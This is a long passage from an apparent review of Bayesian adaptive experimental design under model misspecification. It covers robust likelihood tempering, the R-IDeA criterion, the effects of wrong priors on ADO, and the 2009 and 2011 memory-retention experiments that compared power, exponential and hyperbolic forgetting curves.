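*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* derives a similar remedy from its game against nature. An experimenter who distrusts the model should raise the likelihood to a power below 1 before applying Bayes' rule, so each observation counts less. With normally distributed noise, a power of 0.056 has the same effect on the estimates as assuming a standard deviation about 4.2 times as large.

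The paper tests this on two problems where the model has the right formula for the average outcome but the wrong noise. In a linear regression, the true noise produces more extreme values than the model expects. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of something on different groups, the response rates vary more than the model allows. Each figure below is the typical error in the estimated parameters over 10,000 simulated experiments. The designs were optimized but fixed in advance, so the simulations don't test adaptive designs.

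| Problem | Power on the likelihood | Error, random design | Error, optimized design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 (ordinary Bayes) | 0.682 | 0.257 |
| Regression | 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 |
| A/B test | 1 (ordinary Bayes) | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| A/B test | 0.115 | 0.090 | 0.071 |

In the regression, the ordinary optimized design had 62 percent less error than a random one, even though the noise model was wrong, and the robust version improved on it by only 4 percent. By contrast, optimizing the design did harm when a line was fitted to a curve. The wrong noise model mainly affected the stated certainty. With ordinary Bayesian updating, the true parameters fell inside the reported intervals much less often than they should have.

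In the A/B test, the robust method had about a third less error than the ordinary optimized design. But in a comparison with 100 participants, it put all of them in one group when the power was about 0.15 or lower. This lowered the average error across the two response rates, but it provided no data on the other version, which an experimenter would need to tell which version was better.

Barlas and colleagues replace the likelihood with a loss function, which can give less weight to surprising answers, and use it to update beliefs and choose questions. They compared this with standard adaptive design on four problems with outliers or the wrong noise distribution. Their method often predicted best when the model was wrong. When the model was right, it did worse than the standard method on a problem about drug concentrations because it learned more slowly. In a search for two signal-emitting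 objects, the standard method performed well when the noise distribution was only slightly wrong.

These comparisons depend on a setting that controls how strongly the data count. Barlas and colleagues chose it separately for each problem, from 0.2 in the drug problem to 1 in the regression. They chose 0.2 partly because half of the drug readings could be outliers. An experimenter with real participants would rarely know the outlier rate.

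### Three sources of error

More assumed noise does little to correct questions that come from the wrong places. Tang and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine learning conference AISTATS in May 2026, instead change how the program selects them. They begin by splitting the average squared error over the target distribution into three parts:

error = B + C + 2A

- B, the misspecification bias, is the average squared difference between the best-fitting model and the truth. The data cannot change it.
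- C, the estimation bias, is the average squared difference between the fitted model and the best-fitting one. It depends on the number of observations and where they come from.
- A, the error amplification, is the average product of the two differences, with their signs. It is positive if the fitted model tends to miss the best-fitting model in the same direction as the best-fitting model misses the truth.

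A badly estimated wrong model can predict better than a well-estimated one. Suppose the true value in some situation is 10 and the best-fitting model predicts 12, for a squared error of 4. If the fitted model predicts 15, its squared error is 4 + 9 + 12 = 25. If it predicts 9, it is also 3 away from the best-fitting model's prediction, but its squared error is 4 + 9 − 12 = 1.

Their criterion, R-IDeA (for representative, informative and de-amplifying), multiplies the expected information gain of a question by two factors. The first is higher if the question makes the sample more like the target distribution, and a setting λ determines how much this counts. The second is higher where the current fit is far from the best-fitting model. Since the best-fitting model is unknown, the program trains a stand-in that must match the data while staying at least a distance τ from the current fit.

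The second factor is based on the idea that data are most useful where the two errors have the same sign, because there a move toward the best-fitting model is also a move toward the truth. But the factor measures only the size of the gap. Tang and colleagues offer a proof that a large enough gap guarantees matching signs, and the proof fails. If the truth is 0, the best-fitting model predicts 1 and the current fit predicts −10, the gap is 11 and the signs are opposite. Under their theorem, any gap above 2 would be large enough here, as long as the best-fitting model is never wrong by more than 1. If R-IDeA works, it may be for a simpler reason, such as sending the program to places where models that fit the data disagree.

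In the main results, the method had the lowest error of those compared on all three test problems. The last column shows where other settings made it worse than random sampling.

| Problem | Questions | Truth | Fitted model | Where R-IDeA lost to random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 10 | Quadratic curve | Straight line | λ = 0.25, with a cubic term added to the truth |
| Locating two signal sources | 30 | Source strength 0.4, background 0.4 | Source strength 1, background 0.1 | λ = 1 |
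| Drug concentration in blood | 10 | One absorption route | Two absorption routes | λ = 0.25 |

In 20 runs of the regression, standard adaptive design had a higher error than random sampling at both levels of misspecification, and its results varied widely. R-IDeA had a lower error than random sampling, though its advantage shrank as the true function departed further from a straight line. When the model was correct, all the methods had similar errors.

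This problem can't show that reducing amplification helps, because A is zero for every straight line. The errors of the best-fitting line are uncorrelated with any other line over the target range. Tang and colleagues note that A also vanishes in earlier analyses of linear regression. B is fixed too, at about 5.7 for their quadratic curve, so R-IDeA can only have improved the result by bringing the fitted line closer to the best-fitting one.

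The other two problems are more informative about what makes a good sample. In both, R-IDeA had the lowest error even though its questions matched the target distribution least well. In the search for signal sources, the error of standard adaptive design rose slightly as questions accumulated, even though the questions became more representative. When the model is nonlinear, error evidently depends on more than how well the questions match the target distribution.

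Barlas and colleagues, two of whom also worked on R-IDeA, included R-IDeA in their own comparison, where it did badly. In their version of the drug problem, its error under misspecification was so much higher than the other methods' that they left it off the graph. The misspecification in this comparison came from outliers or the wrong noise instead of the wrong formula. R-IDeA changes which experiments are chosen but still updates beliefs by the ordinary Bayes' rule, so a corrupt reading counts as much as a good one. An experimenter who doesn't know which kind of misspecification to expect has no clear reason to prefer either R-IDeA or Barlas and colleagues' method.

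### Who writes the truth

Feng (2015), in *Optimal Bayesian experimental design in the presence of model error*, already tested designs on simulated data from models that the design calculation had not considered. Feng also added terms to the model to represent its possible errors. *Optimal experimental design* says that methods that rely on the researcher to build a better model are at best a partial solution. It describes an alternative that fits one model but uses a second to predict what data each design will produce, though someone still has to supply the second model.

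Researchers running a simulation also have to choose the true process that generates the data. In the gambling study, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues set the parameters of cumulative prospect theory so that expected utility theory could not match it, and for their yes-or-no problem they picked the true processes with the highest misspecification. These choices are reasonable for showing that a bias can occur, but they don't show how large it is in people, whose true process is unknown.

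In these studies, random sampling also has an advantage it would rarely have in a laboratory, because it draws questions from the same distribution that the researchers use for scoring. A psychologist can't calculate ALB for a real participant, since the best-fitting model is unknown. The nearest substitute is to set aside some randomly chosen questions and check whether a model fitted to adaptive data predicts the answers to them worse than one fitted to random data.

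In all of these studies, the task was to predict answers or estimate parameters within one class of models. If the candidates included both the quadratic and the straight line, testing only at the two ends of the range could not distinguish them, because both can pass through the same two points. The program would have to test somewhere in between, and those observations would show where the line was wrong.

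## Simulations of choosing between models

In the first simulations that used ADO to choose between models, ADO quickly identified the correct one. But one of the candidate models had generated the simulated participant's responses, so these simulations could show only how fast ADO finds the correct model when it is among the candidates.

### A truth that is on the list

In Cavagnaro and colleagues' 2009 simulation, the candidates were the power and exponential models, and the exponential was true. They also compared ADO with two other ways of choosing lags, each with 30 observations per stage. One picked a random lag between 0 and 100 seconds for each stage. The other used ten lags from a 1999 retention study (0, 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 21, 35, 59 and 99 seconds), with three observations at each.

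ADO gave the exponential model a probability above 0.95 after three stages, or 90 observations. Random lags took six stages, or 180 observations, to reach 0.90, and the fixed list also needed about twice as many observations as ADO. These figures describe typical runs for one simulated participant. When Cavagnaro and colleagues repeated the simulation, random selection occasionally picked a good lag and did very well, and unlucky answers sometimes slowed ADO.

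This participant's b of 0.0833 was very unusual under the experiment's prior. The exponential model's prior on b was a Beta(1, 80) distribution, which has a mean of about 0.012 and gives values above 0.0833 a probability of (1 − 0.0833)^80, or about one in a thousand. That explains why the first batch of answers favored the wrong model. At the first lag, 16.1 seconds, the exponential model predicted about 17 correct answers out of 30, averaged over its prior, and the power model predicted about 12. The participant gave 7. The participant's memory was exponential, but they forgot so quickly that they looked more like a typical participant under the power model until later batches corrected the error.

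ADO's developers used the same approach elsewhere. Cavagnaro and colleagues also used memory retention for the proof of concept in their 2010 paper. In *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments*, Cavagnaro, Gonzalez and colleagues (2013) ran simulations to distinguish four theories of risky choice: expected utility, weighted expected utility, original prospect theory and cumulative prospect theory. The 2009 retention paper mentions another simulation, of how children place numbers on a line. ADO greatly reduced the trials needed to tell whether a simulated child used a linear or a logarithmic scale.

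In Sun's 2012 simulations, some participants' memory followed a third curve, different from both candidate models, and ADO favored the candidate that most resembled the true process. The 2009 retention simulation included no such participants.

### Beliefs can move without improving

Sloman and colleagues showed in 2024 that a misinformative prior can mislead ADO even when the true model is among the candidates. ADO uses the prior both to interpret answers and to forecast them. A deliberately vague prior may be reasonable for interpreting answers but still produce bad forecasts.

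Sloman and colleagues therefore separate the gain that the program expects from what they call the expected focal divergence. This is the average distance that an answer moves the program's probabilities when the answers come from the real population. They show that it is the sum of three terms:

- response variability, the entropy of the answers that people really give
- surprisal, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real frequencies of the answers and the predicted ones
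- hindsight, the average log probability that the hypotheses give to an answer, weighted by their probabilities after that answer (zero or less when there are only a few possible answers)

In the earlier example with models A and B, A predicts recall of 0.30 at 35 seconds and B predicts 0.10, so the program predicts recall 20 percent of the time. The three terms give an expected gain of 0.500 + 0 − 0.468 = 0.032 nats. Now suppose that B's 0.10 is an average over its parameters, and that the participant follows B but has an exceptionally good memory and recalls 60 percent of words at that lag. The first answer then changes the model probabilities by an average of 0.673 + 0.382 − 0.973 = 0.082 nats, two and a half times the forecast. But most of this change is toward A, because each recalled word triples the odds in A's favor. The surprisal is large because the prior is wrong, and the program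 has no way to count this against its conclusion.

Movement can also be uninformative without being misleading. Sloman and colleagues use a model of multiple-choice tests in which a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty x correctly with probability

0.2 + 0.8/(1 + e^(−2.72(θ − x)))

The 0.2 is the chance of guessing right. A person with an ability of −2 gets a question of difficulty 0 right about 20 percent of the time, almost entirely by guessing. If the prior is centered on 0 but the population is centered on −2, the posterior moves further than the program forecasts, partly because guesses are hard to predict. In simulations, this extra movement did not bring the estimates to the true abilities any faster.

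### Measuring a person with the wrong prior

Sloman and colleagues first tested ADO on parameter estimation, where it performed well. In the ability test, ADO asked 31 questions, choosing each question's difficulty from 31 levels between −3 and 3 and repeating levels as needed. The fixed design used each level once. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated tests for each combination of design, population and prior, and measured the log probability that the program assigned to the person's true ability.

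ADO did better than the fixed design in every comparison. Even with a wrong prior, it ended ahead of a fixed design with the right one. A wide prior generally recovered faster than a narrow one. In one comparison, the wide prior was centered on the right value but matched the population less well than the narrow one. It still recovered faster because it left more room to respond to unexpected answers.

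The second test simulated a memory experiment with the power model. One population had mostly high forgetting rates and the other mostly low ones. The test paired each population with four priors: the correct one, the other population's, a uniform one, and one chosen to spread the predicted curves as widely as possible. Each pairing was run 100 times with each of two designs, for a total of 1,600 simulated experiments of 100 trials each. ADO could choose any lag from 0 to 100 seconds, in whole seconds. The fixed design used each of the ten lags from the 1999 study ten times.

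ADO again did better than the fixed design under every prior, but here the choice of prior mattered more than the choice of design. The fixed design with the correct prior generally did better than ADO with the other population's prior or with the prior that spread the curves. Some of ADO's advantage may come from having 101 lags to choose from, while the fixed design had only ten.

For estimation, Sloman and colleagues recommend a prior that is spread evenly over the parameters rather than over the predicted curves. With enough trials, this prior gave estimates about as accurate as those from the correct prior. Accurate prior knowledge is still valuable when there are few trials, which is when ADO is most attractive.

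A wrong prior does limited harm in estimation because it changes only the starting weight of each parameter value, not its predictions, and data can correct the weights.

### Choosing a model with the wrong prior

Data correct a wrong prior less easily when the hypotheses are whole models, whose predictions are averages over that prior. Sloman and colleagues showed the consequences by simulating a choice between the power and exponential models, with even odds at the start and two priors on the parameters:

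- Prior A is uniform. In both models, a and b can take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability.
- Prior B favors high initial recall, with a following Beta(2, 1) in both models. It also favors slow forgetting, with b following Beta(1, 4) in the power model and Beta(1, 80) in the exponential one. It is the same prior that Cavagnaro and colleagues used in their 2009 simulation.

Both look like reasonable attempts at neutrality. Prior A treats all parameter values alike, and prior B produces a very wide variety of forgetting curves. But averaging each formula over each prior gives quite different predictions for the probability of recall:

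| Lag | Exponential, prior A | Power, prior A | Exponential, prior B | Power, prior B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 10 s | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 50 s | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 100 s | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

A word recalled after 10 seconds is evidence for the power model under prior A but for the exponential model under prior B.

Each prior described one population correctly and the other incorrectly. Sloman and colleagues simulated 100 experiments for every combination of design, prior, population and true model, again 1,600 in all. The true model was always one of the two candidates, and its initial probability of 0.5 was also correct, so only the priors on a and b could be wrong.

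When the prior matched the population, the probability of the true model rose steadily, and faster with ADO than with the fixed design. When the prior did not match, the results at first favored the wrong model, and ADO made this worse.

The first trial shows how ADO can add to the error. Suppose the experimenter uses prior A, but the participant comes from population B and has a memory that follows the exponential model. The lag with the highest expected information gain is about 50 seconds. At that lag, the exponential model under prior A predicts almost no recall, but participants like this one recall 41 percent of words on average. The first answer moves the log odds toward the power model by an average of 0.97, compared with 0.57 for a lag drawn from the fixed list. With the mismatch reversed, ADO starts at about 9 seconds, and the corresponding figures are 0.29 and 0.15. ADO picks the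 lag at which the two models' averaged predictions differ most clearly, and a wrong prior can make that lag the most misleading one.

In both mismatches, the first answer also favors the power model when the participant really has a power-law memory, in which case the error happens to help. This matters for reading the published results because Sloman and colleagues average the log probability of the true model over both kinds of participant, which gives confident mistakes great weight. If half of the experiments gave the true model a probability of 0.999 and half gave it 0.001, the average log probability would correspond to a probability of only about 0.03. The average can therefore favor the wrong model even when many experiments favor the right one.

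### Wrong at the start, though not forever

Sloman and colleagues call each candidate "effectively misspecified a priori" in this situation, even though one of the formulas is exactly right. They mean that the true model's predictions, averaged over the wrong prior, do not match the population's answers. At the start of the experiment, the program compares the models' averaged predictions, and all of them can be wrong.

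They illustrate this with two models that differ only in how much a person's responses vary. The standard deviation is 10 in model A and 11 in model B, and each model's average response is unknown. Everyone in the population follows A. But the experimenter's prior for A's average is in the wrong region, while the prior for B's average happens to cover the responses people actually give. Most participants then seem to provide strong evidence for B because of the priors on the averages, even though the comparison was meant to be about variability.

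The resemblance to a case where all candidate models are wrong ends as data accumulate, because Bayesian updating will eventually identify the true model if it had a nonzero prior probability. If the true process is not among the candidates, its probability stays at zero. Sloman and colleagues name this second kind of misspecification as one of the most important factors their study leaves out.

In the simulations, recovery was faster when the wrong prior was uniform than when it was prior B. Sloman and colleagues suggest that a uniform prior may adapt better, but the comparison can't establish this because the two cases also differed in their populations and initial errors.

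The densities of the two priors suggest another reason. In the exponential model, prior B is nowhere more than 160 times as dense as the uniform prior. Replacing B with the uniform prior can therefore reduce the probability that the model gives to any series of answers by a factor of at most 160, however long the experiment lasts. There is no comparable limit when B replaces the uniform prior. At b = 0.5, an ordinary value in population A, the density of prior B is less than 10^−21 times the uniform density. The data may have to outweigh this very low prior density before the exponential model gives much weight to the right parameter values.

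These results qualify an early claim about ADO. In the report of their 2009 experiments with people, Cavagnaro and colleagues wrote that "the data will quickly trump all but the most pathological prior distributions," so a different prior should not change the conclusions. Their reason was that the program updates its parameter distributions after every stage. Updating does improve each model's later predictions, but the Bayes factor for the whole experiment multiplies the factors from all the stages, and the program never rescores the early answers with the improved parameters. If the first ten answers favor a wrong model over the true one by a factor of a hundred, later answers must favor the true model by the same factor just to restore even odds.

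The claim is reasonable for long experiments whose priors give at least some real weight to every plausible parameter value, but it is less reassuring for a clinic that stops after 20 or 30 questions. The dangerous priors are also not always obviously unreasonable. Using prior B on population A is an extreme test, because half of the exponential participants in that population have b above 0.5 and after 10 seconds recall less than 1 percent of what they could recall at first. Real people rarely forget word lists so completely. But the reverse error is easy to make. An experimenter who wanted to be neutral might well choose a uniform prior for people who forget slowly, and that combination also favored the wrong model at first.

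The same problem can arise within a single model. If the experimenter wants to measure one parameter and treats the others as a nuisance, the program compares predictions averaged over the nuisance parameters. For example, a clinician might want only a patient's discount rate, but the model also includes a parameter for how consistently the patient chooses. Sloman and colleagues note that their results for choosing between models apply to such cases, rather than their more favorable results for estimation.

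### Possible remedies

One remedy is to estimate the parameters before trying to choose a model. In a study of delay discounting, Cavagnaro, Aranovich and colleagues used the first three quarters of an 80-trial experiment for estimation, then used the results to select questions that distinguished between the models. Another remedy is to use earlier participants' data to improve the prior for later ones, as Kim and colleagues did. Sloman and colleagues regard both as promising but note that 80 trials may be too many when each is an unpleasant medical test, and that in an educational examination it may be unfair to let one person's prior depend on how others answered.

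Sloman and colleagues also tried to make the program balance the two aims by itself. They repeated all their model-choice simulations with total entropy utility, a score that the statistician D. M. Borth proposed in 1975, and found no consistent improvement. The score measures the information that an answer should give about the model and its parameters together. It equals the usual score for choosing a model plus the information expected about the parameters once the model is known. It gives equal weight to information about the model and information about any parameter, so it does not favor the parameters that would correct a misleading comparison.

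A third proposal is to explore more early in the experiment. The program would add a bonus to a question's expected gain when that gain is highly variable, so it would ask some questions of uncertain value at first, then return to those with the highest expected gain as the uncertainty fell. Sloman and colleagues outline such a rule but leave thorough testing to future work. If the program calculated the bonus from the candidate models, it would still give no special weight to questions where all of them are wrong.

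Their most practical recommendation is to simulate the experiment before testing anyone. The experimenter simulates participants from several populations, including some that don't match the prior, and checks whether ADO still identifies the model that generated the answers. This requires no extra trials from real people. The experimenter could also simulate participants whose curves match none of the candidate models, as in Sun's simulations. There would then be no correct model to identify, but the experimenter could see whether the selected model changed with the design.

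### A truth richer than the theories

Suppose, for example, that a participant's recall falls exponentially toward a floor of 0.1, so that recall after t seconds is 0.1 + 0.6e^(−0.1t). The floor might represent words that the participant has learned permanently. Neither the power model nor the exponential model can reproduce this curve, but one can fit a and b in each model and compare the best fits.

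With 300 trials divided equally among lags of 0, 5 and 20 seconds, the likelihood ratio would typically be about 12 to 1 in favor of the exponential model. With the same number of trials divided among lags of 0, 10 and 99 seconds, it would be about 1,900 to 1 in favor of the power model. The early part of the curve looks exponential, but an exponential curve that fits it predicts almost no recall after a minute and a half. The 2009 ADO simulation used lags of about 96 seconds for its second and third batches for this reason. If a participant's recall levels off at a floor above zero, words recalled at those lags would count as evidence for the power model, even though it is also wrong for that participant.

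This comparison ignores the priors on a and b, and an adaptive program would not keep to three lags. But it does show that the ranking of wrong models can depend on which lags are tested, even when the models have flexible parameters. The stronger result also comes from the design with the wider range of lags, so a wide range does not guarantee that the winning model resembles the true process.

In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* (2022), Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman raised a broader objection to letting theories guide experiments. They simulated communities of scientists who chose experiments, built theories from the results and learned from one another. Some scientists tried to confirm a theory, some tried to refute one, and others chose experiments on which existing theories disagreed, which is close to what ADO does. Scientists who chose experiments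 at random developed the theories that predicted their world best. The others often explained their own data well but badly misrepresented the world, because their data were less varied or less representative and therefore easier to explain.

This result seems to contradict the 2009 retention simulation, where random lags took twice as many observations as ADO, but the two simulations set different tasks. In the retention study, the right formula was already on the list and the program only had to identify it. The simulated scientists in Dubova and colleagues' study had to construct their theories from the data, so a region they never sampled could not influence those theories. Random sampling also has the same advantage as in the simulations with a single wrong model when theories are tested on how well they predict the world as a whole. A researcher who cares mainly about a few rare situations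 would have less reason to sample at random.

ADO's developers had already accepted part of this objection. In their 2009 report on experiments with people, Cavagnaro and colleagues wrote that ADO's designs are optimal only for distinguishing the candidate models, and that data collected to separate three retention models might be poor for separating a power model from a logarithmic one. They therefore recommended using ADO for confirmatory work, after other research has narrowed the field to a few strong competitors, and including every serious competitor from the start. An experimenter who follows this advice still needs a way to detect a missing serious competitor, and the trials ADO selects to separate the existing candidates may not provide one.

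## Experiments on memory retention

In 2009, Cavagnaro and colleagues ran the first experiment to use ADO with people, to test whether forgetting follows the power, exponential or hyperbolic model. Two of the four groups of participants produced strong evidence for the power model, but results from the other two were inconclusive, with the power model ranked last.

### Twenty people and three curves

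In each trial, the participant saw six common one-syllable nouns at a rate of two per second and had five seconds to rehearse them. The participant then read aloud unrelated words that appeared one at a time, which prevented further rehearsal. After a lag of 1 to 40 seconds, the participant had up to a minute to type as many of the six nouns as possible.

The program chose three lags for each participant, who did nine trials at each lag, giving 54 responses per lag and 162 in all. The program then updated its probabilities before choosing lags for the next participant. Cavagnaro and colleagues ran the experiment four times with five undergraduates each time, 20 in total. All four experiments started from the same priors and shared no data.

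| Experiment | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.525 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Experiment 2 favored the power model by about 10 to 1 over the hyperbolic model and 31 to 1 over the exponential model. In Experiment 4, the odds were roughly 330 to 1 and 1,000 to 1, respectively. (The paper's text gives the power model a probability of 0.992 in Experiment 4 and appears to swap these two Bayes factors.) The power model ranked last in Experiments 1 and 3, but the largest Bayes factor against it was only 5.6, so neither experiment ruled it out.

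If everyone follows the same formula and each group has its own parameter values, the experiments can be combined by multiplying their Bayes factors. The combined odds favor the power model over the hyperbolic model by about 250 to 1 and over the exponential model by about 2,400 to 1. But nearly all of this evidence comes from Experiment 4. Without it, the odds favor the hyperbolic model over the power model by about 1.3 to 1, and the power model over the exponential by only 2.4 to 1.

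### How two experiments diverged

Cavagnaro and colleagues show the first two stages of Experiments 2 and 3 in detail. Both experiments began with the same lags because they began with the same priors.

| Experiment | Stage | Lags (seconds) | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1, 7, 12 | 0.584 | 0.107 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 11, 36 | 0.911 | 0.010 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 5 (final) | | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
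| 3 | 1 | 1, 7, 12 | 0.543 | 0.173 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 2 | 1, 9, 35 | 0.098 | 0.336 | 0.566 |
| 3 | 5 (final) | | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.507 |

The two experiments agreed after the first participant. The second participant in Experiment 2 then shifted the odds between the power and hyperbolic models by a factor of about 6 toward the power model, while the second participant in Experiment 3 shifted them by a factor of about 11 toward the hyperbolic model. The last three participants in each experiment supplied three fifths of its data, but the final probabilities are close to those after stage 2, and the models finished in the order that the second participant's answers had produced.

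The choice of lags cannot explain this split, because the lags at stage 2 were almost the same in both experiments. But according to Cavagnaro and colleagues, the participant in Experiment 2 remembered more words overall than the one in Experiment 3, especially at the longest lag.

The program could easily wrongly treat a difference like this as information about the shape of forgetting, because it assumed that all five participants in an experiment shared the same values of a and b. The first participant had answered only at lags of up to 12 seconds, so all the data on longer lags came from the second. If both people forget exponentially but the second forgets more slowly, a single curve through their combined data drops steeply at first and then flattens, as a power curve does. If the second person forgets faster instead, the combined data keep falling, which counts against the power model.

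### Noise, real differences or a missing model

Cavagnaro and colleagues suspect that variation between participants caused the inconsistency, and consider two versions of this idea. In one, the variation is noise. The models treat the 54 responses at each lag as separate tosses of a biased coin. If real responses vary more than such tosses would, an extreme result can lead the program to favor the wrong model. The variation at stage 2 of Experiments 2 and 3 was near the upper limit of what coin tosses would produce.

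The method could plausibly have added extra noise, because the 54 responses came from nine lists of six words and a lapse of attention can affect a whole list. If the correlation between words on the same list were 0.2, the variance of the number recalled would double, and the logarithm of the odds from each result would be about half as large. Odds of 11 to 1 would shrink to about 3 to 1, and odds of 1,000 to 1 to about 32 to 1. But the paper describes the noise in the four experiments as consistent with the coin-toss assumption, so extra noise remains a conjecture.

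In the other version, people follow different formulas. Most might forget according to a power law, while a minority forget exponentially or hyperbolically. Cavagnaro and colleagues call this the more interesting possibility. They recommend testing the same person at every stage, which would reduce the noise from switching participants and reveal real individual differences.

Bad luck could explain why the power model ended with a low probability in two of the four experiments, even if it is true for everyone. Suppose that it is, and that the program's other assumptions hold. On average over many experiments, the final odds against the true model equal the starting odds, which were 2 to 1. The power model can therefore end with a probability of 0.093 or less, which means odds against it of almost 10 to 1, in at most about one experiment in five. It can end at 0.151 or less in at most about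 36 percent of them. The real frequencies may be much lower than these limits. It is much harder to argue that everyone forgets exponentially, because a result like Experiment 4 would then occur in at most about one experiment in 500. For the hyperbolic model, the limit is about one in 170.

These explanations all keep the right formula on the list. The results would also make sense if none of the three models were right. Imagine two participants whose recall falls exponentially toward a floor, with different floors and different speeds:

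- participant 1: 0.30 + 0.50e^(−0.15t)
- participant 2: 0.05 + 0.75e^(−0.06t)

Both participants obey the same formula, which is not among the candidates. Each answers 54 times at lags of 1, 10 and 36 seconds, close to the lags at stage 2. If they recall words at exactly the rates this formula gives, the odds are about 8 to 1 for the best-fitting power curve over the best-fitting exponential for participant 1, and about 9 to 1 for the exponential for participant 2. These odds are about as large as the shifts at stage 2, and they can arise without extra noise or people following different laws.

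The published data are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities. Each participant provided results at only three lags, and each model has two adjustable parameters, which leaves one spare data point per person for detecting that a curve has the wrong shape. Combining participants provides more points but makes it hard to separate errors in the formula from differences between people. Cavagnaro and colleagues describe the fits of all three models as bad and often similar. They do not report testing whether the winning model could have produced the data, as someone following Gelman and Shalizi's approach would.

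The 40-second limit on lags in the tests with real people also made it harder to tell the models apart. The 2009 simulation relied on lags of about 96 seconds to separate the exponential from the power model. The tests with people also could not have detected a floor that appears only after a minute.

Cavagnaro and colleagues concluded that ADO works "as advertised" and that their results supported the power model much more definitively than any earlier experiment that they knew of, but said that the failure to replicate the result in Experiments 1 and 3 tempered this conclusion. Their claim about ADO is fair if it means that the program selected sensible lags for separating three given curves. Two clear results out of four are hard to interpret as evidence about memory without knowing why the others differed.

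Their advice to list every serious competitor from the start is also hard to follow in this field. They left out the logarithmic curve, in which recall falls in proportion to the logarithm of time, although it was among the best-fitting curves in David Rubin and Amy Wenzel's 1996 review of retention data. The curve eventually predicts negative recall, so it needs a cutoff at zero, but that may not matter over 40 seconds.

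### The 2011 follow-up

Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung (2011), in *Model discrimination through adaptive experimentation*, returned to the problem but compared only the power and exponential models. They tested ADO against two control conditions that did not adapt the lags. The results clearly favored the power model.

Removing the hyperbolic model would not by itself have made the 2009 results agree. If the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the power model's probability is 0.15 in Experiment 1, 0.97 in Experiment 2, 0.31 in Experiment 3 and above 0.99 in Experiment 4. This calculation uses lags chosen for comparing three models, and the program might have chosen better ones for comparing two. Still, the calculation suggests that the clearer result in 2011 was not due only to comparing fewer models.

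The shorter list of models also limits what can be concluded from the result. Outperforming the exponential model is good evidence that the proportion of memories lost each second shrinks with time. But that proportion also shrinks under the hyperbolic model and under any curve that levels off above zero, and the comparison included neither. The hyperbolic model had performed best in Experiment 3 of the 2009 study, so it should have been included according to that paper's advice.

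The control conditions can show that adaptive lags separate two models better than fixed lags do, but not that either model is true. A design that efficiently separates two wrong models would also do well in this comparison.

### How averaging can create a power curve

Data averaged across people can follow a power curve even if no one's memory does. Suppose that one person's probability of recall after t seconds is e^(−0.02t) and another's is e^(−0.3t). Every 10 seconds, the first person's probability falls by about 18 percent and the second's by about 95 percent. Their average falls by 57 percent in the first 10 seconds, by 23 percent in the next 10 and by 18 percent in the 10 after that. The second person soon remembers almost nothing, so the average increasingly reflects the first. An experimenter who saw only the average would reject the exponential model, although it is exactly right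 for both people.

With a continuous range of forgetting rates, the average can match the other two candidates exactly:

- If the rates b follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the average of e^(−bt) is 1/(1 + mt), which is the hyperbolic model.
- If they follow a gamma distribution with shape k and scale 1, the average is (t + 1)^(−k), which is the power model.

This matters for the 2009 study because the program treated five people as one. Differences in how fast they forgot could have produced some of the support for the power model in Experiments 2 and 4. The effect is hard to predict, since the participants answered at different lags and the combined data were not a simple average. Averaging is also a poor explanation for Experiments 1 and 3, because it flattens the later part of a curve, which can make exponential forgetting look like a power law but not the reverse.

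The obvious remedy is to analyze each participant's data separately. John Wixted and Ebbe Ebbesen, whose earlier data provided the priors for the 2009 experiments, did this in *Genuine power curves in forgetting* (1997). Testing the same participant at every stage of an ADO experiment would also avoid mixing data from different people.

But some words may also be forgotten faster than others, such as dull nouns faster than vivid ones, and one person's recall rate is an average over many words. If memory for each word fades exponentially at its own rate, the two formulas above apply within a single person, and that person's overall recall can follow a hyperbolic or power curve exactly. Testing one participant for longer would only measure this curve more precisely.

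In that case, the power model would correctly describe the proportion of words recalled, and the exponential model would correctly describe how each word is forgotten. A psychologist might accept both. ADO, as used in 2009, treats them as mutually exclusive and would give the power model nearly all the probability, because the data only include how many words a participant recalls. That answer would be right if the psychologist wants to predict recall rates, but not if the goal is to explain how a memory fades.

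### More precise data on the shape of forgetting

The best evidence that all three candidate models are wrong comes from a much larger data set. Wenzel and her co-authors studied three cued-recall tasks and two recognition tasks. In each task, 100 participants completed 18 recall trials or 27 recognition trials at each of 10 delays. Each delay was a number of intervening items, from 0 to 99, rather than a length of time.

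That gives at least 1,800 responses at every delay in every task. At a recall rate of 50%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point if the responses are independent. For the 54 responses that one ADO participant gave at a lag, it is almost 7 points. The researchers described their data as the first in experimental psychology precise enough to distinguish clearly among simple functions. None of the 105 two-parameter functions they tried fitted adequately.

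One more complicated function fitted all five tasks:

y = a₁e^(−t/1.15) + a₂e^(−t/T₂) + a₃

The first term describes a part of memory that fades very quickly. After five intervening items, about 1 percent of it is left. The second term describes a part that fades more slowly. T₂ was 28 in the three recall tasks and in one of the recognition tasks, so about a sixth of this part remains after 50 items. In the other recognition task, which asked participants whether items were old or new, T₂ was 13. The last term, a constant, represents memories that do not fade over the range tested.

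The power, exponential and hyperbolic models each have two parameters, and none includes a floor or two speeds of forgetting. If memory for short word lists has these features, none of ADO's candidate models was correct. The power model might still win many comparisons, because its long tail can approximate a slow component and a constant better than an exponential curve can.

The function is a sum of exponentials, which averaging over people with different forgetting rates can produce, so it could be another artifact. But the researchers found that the same function fitted individuals' recall data, with parameters that varied with gender and scholastic aptitude scores. The function could still be an artifact of averaging over items.

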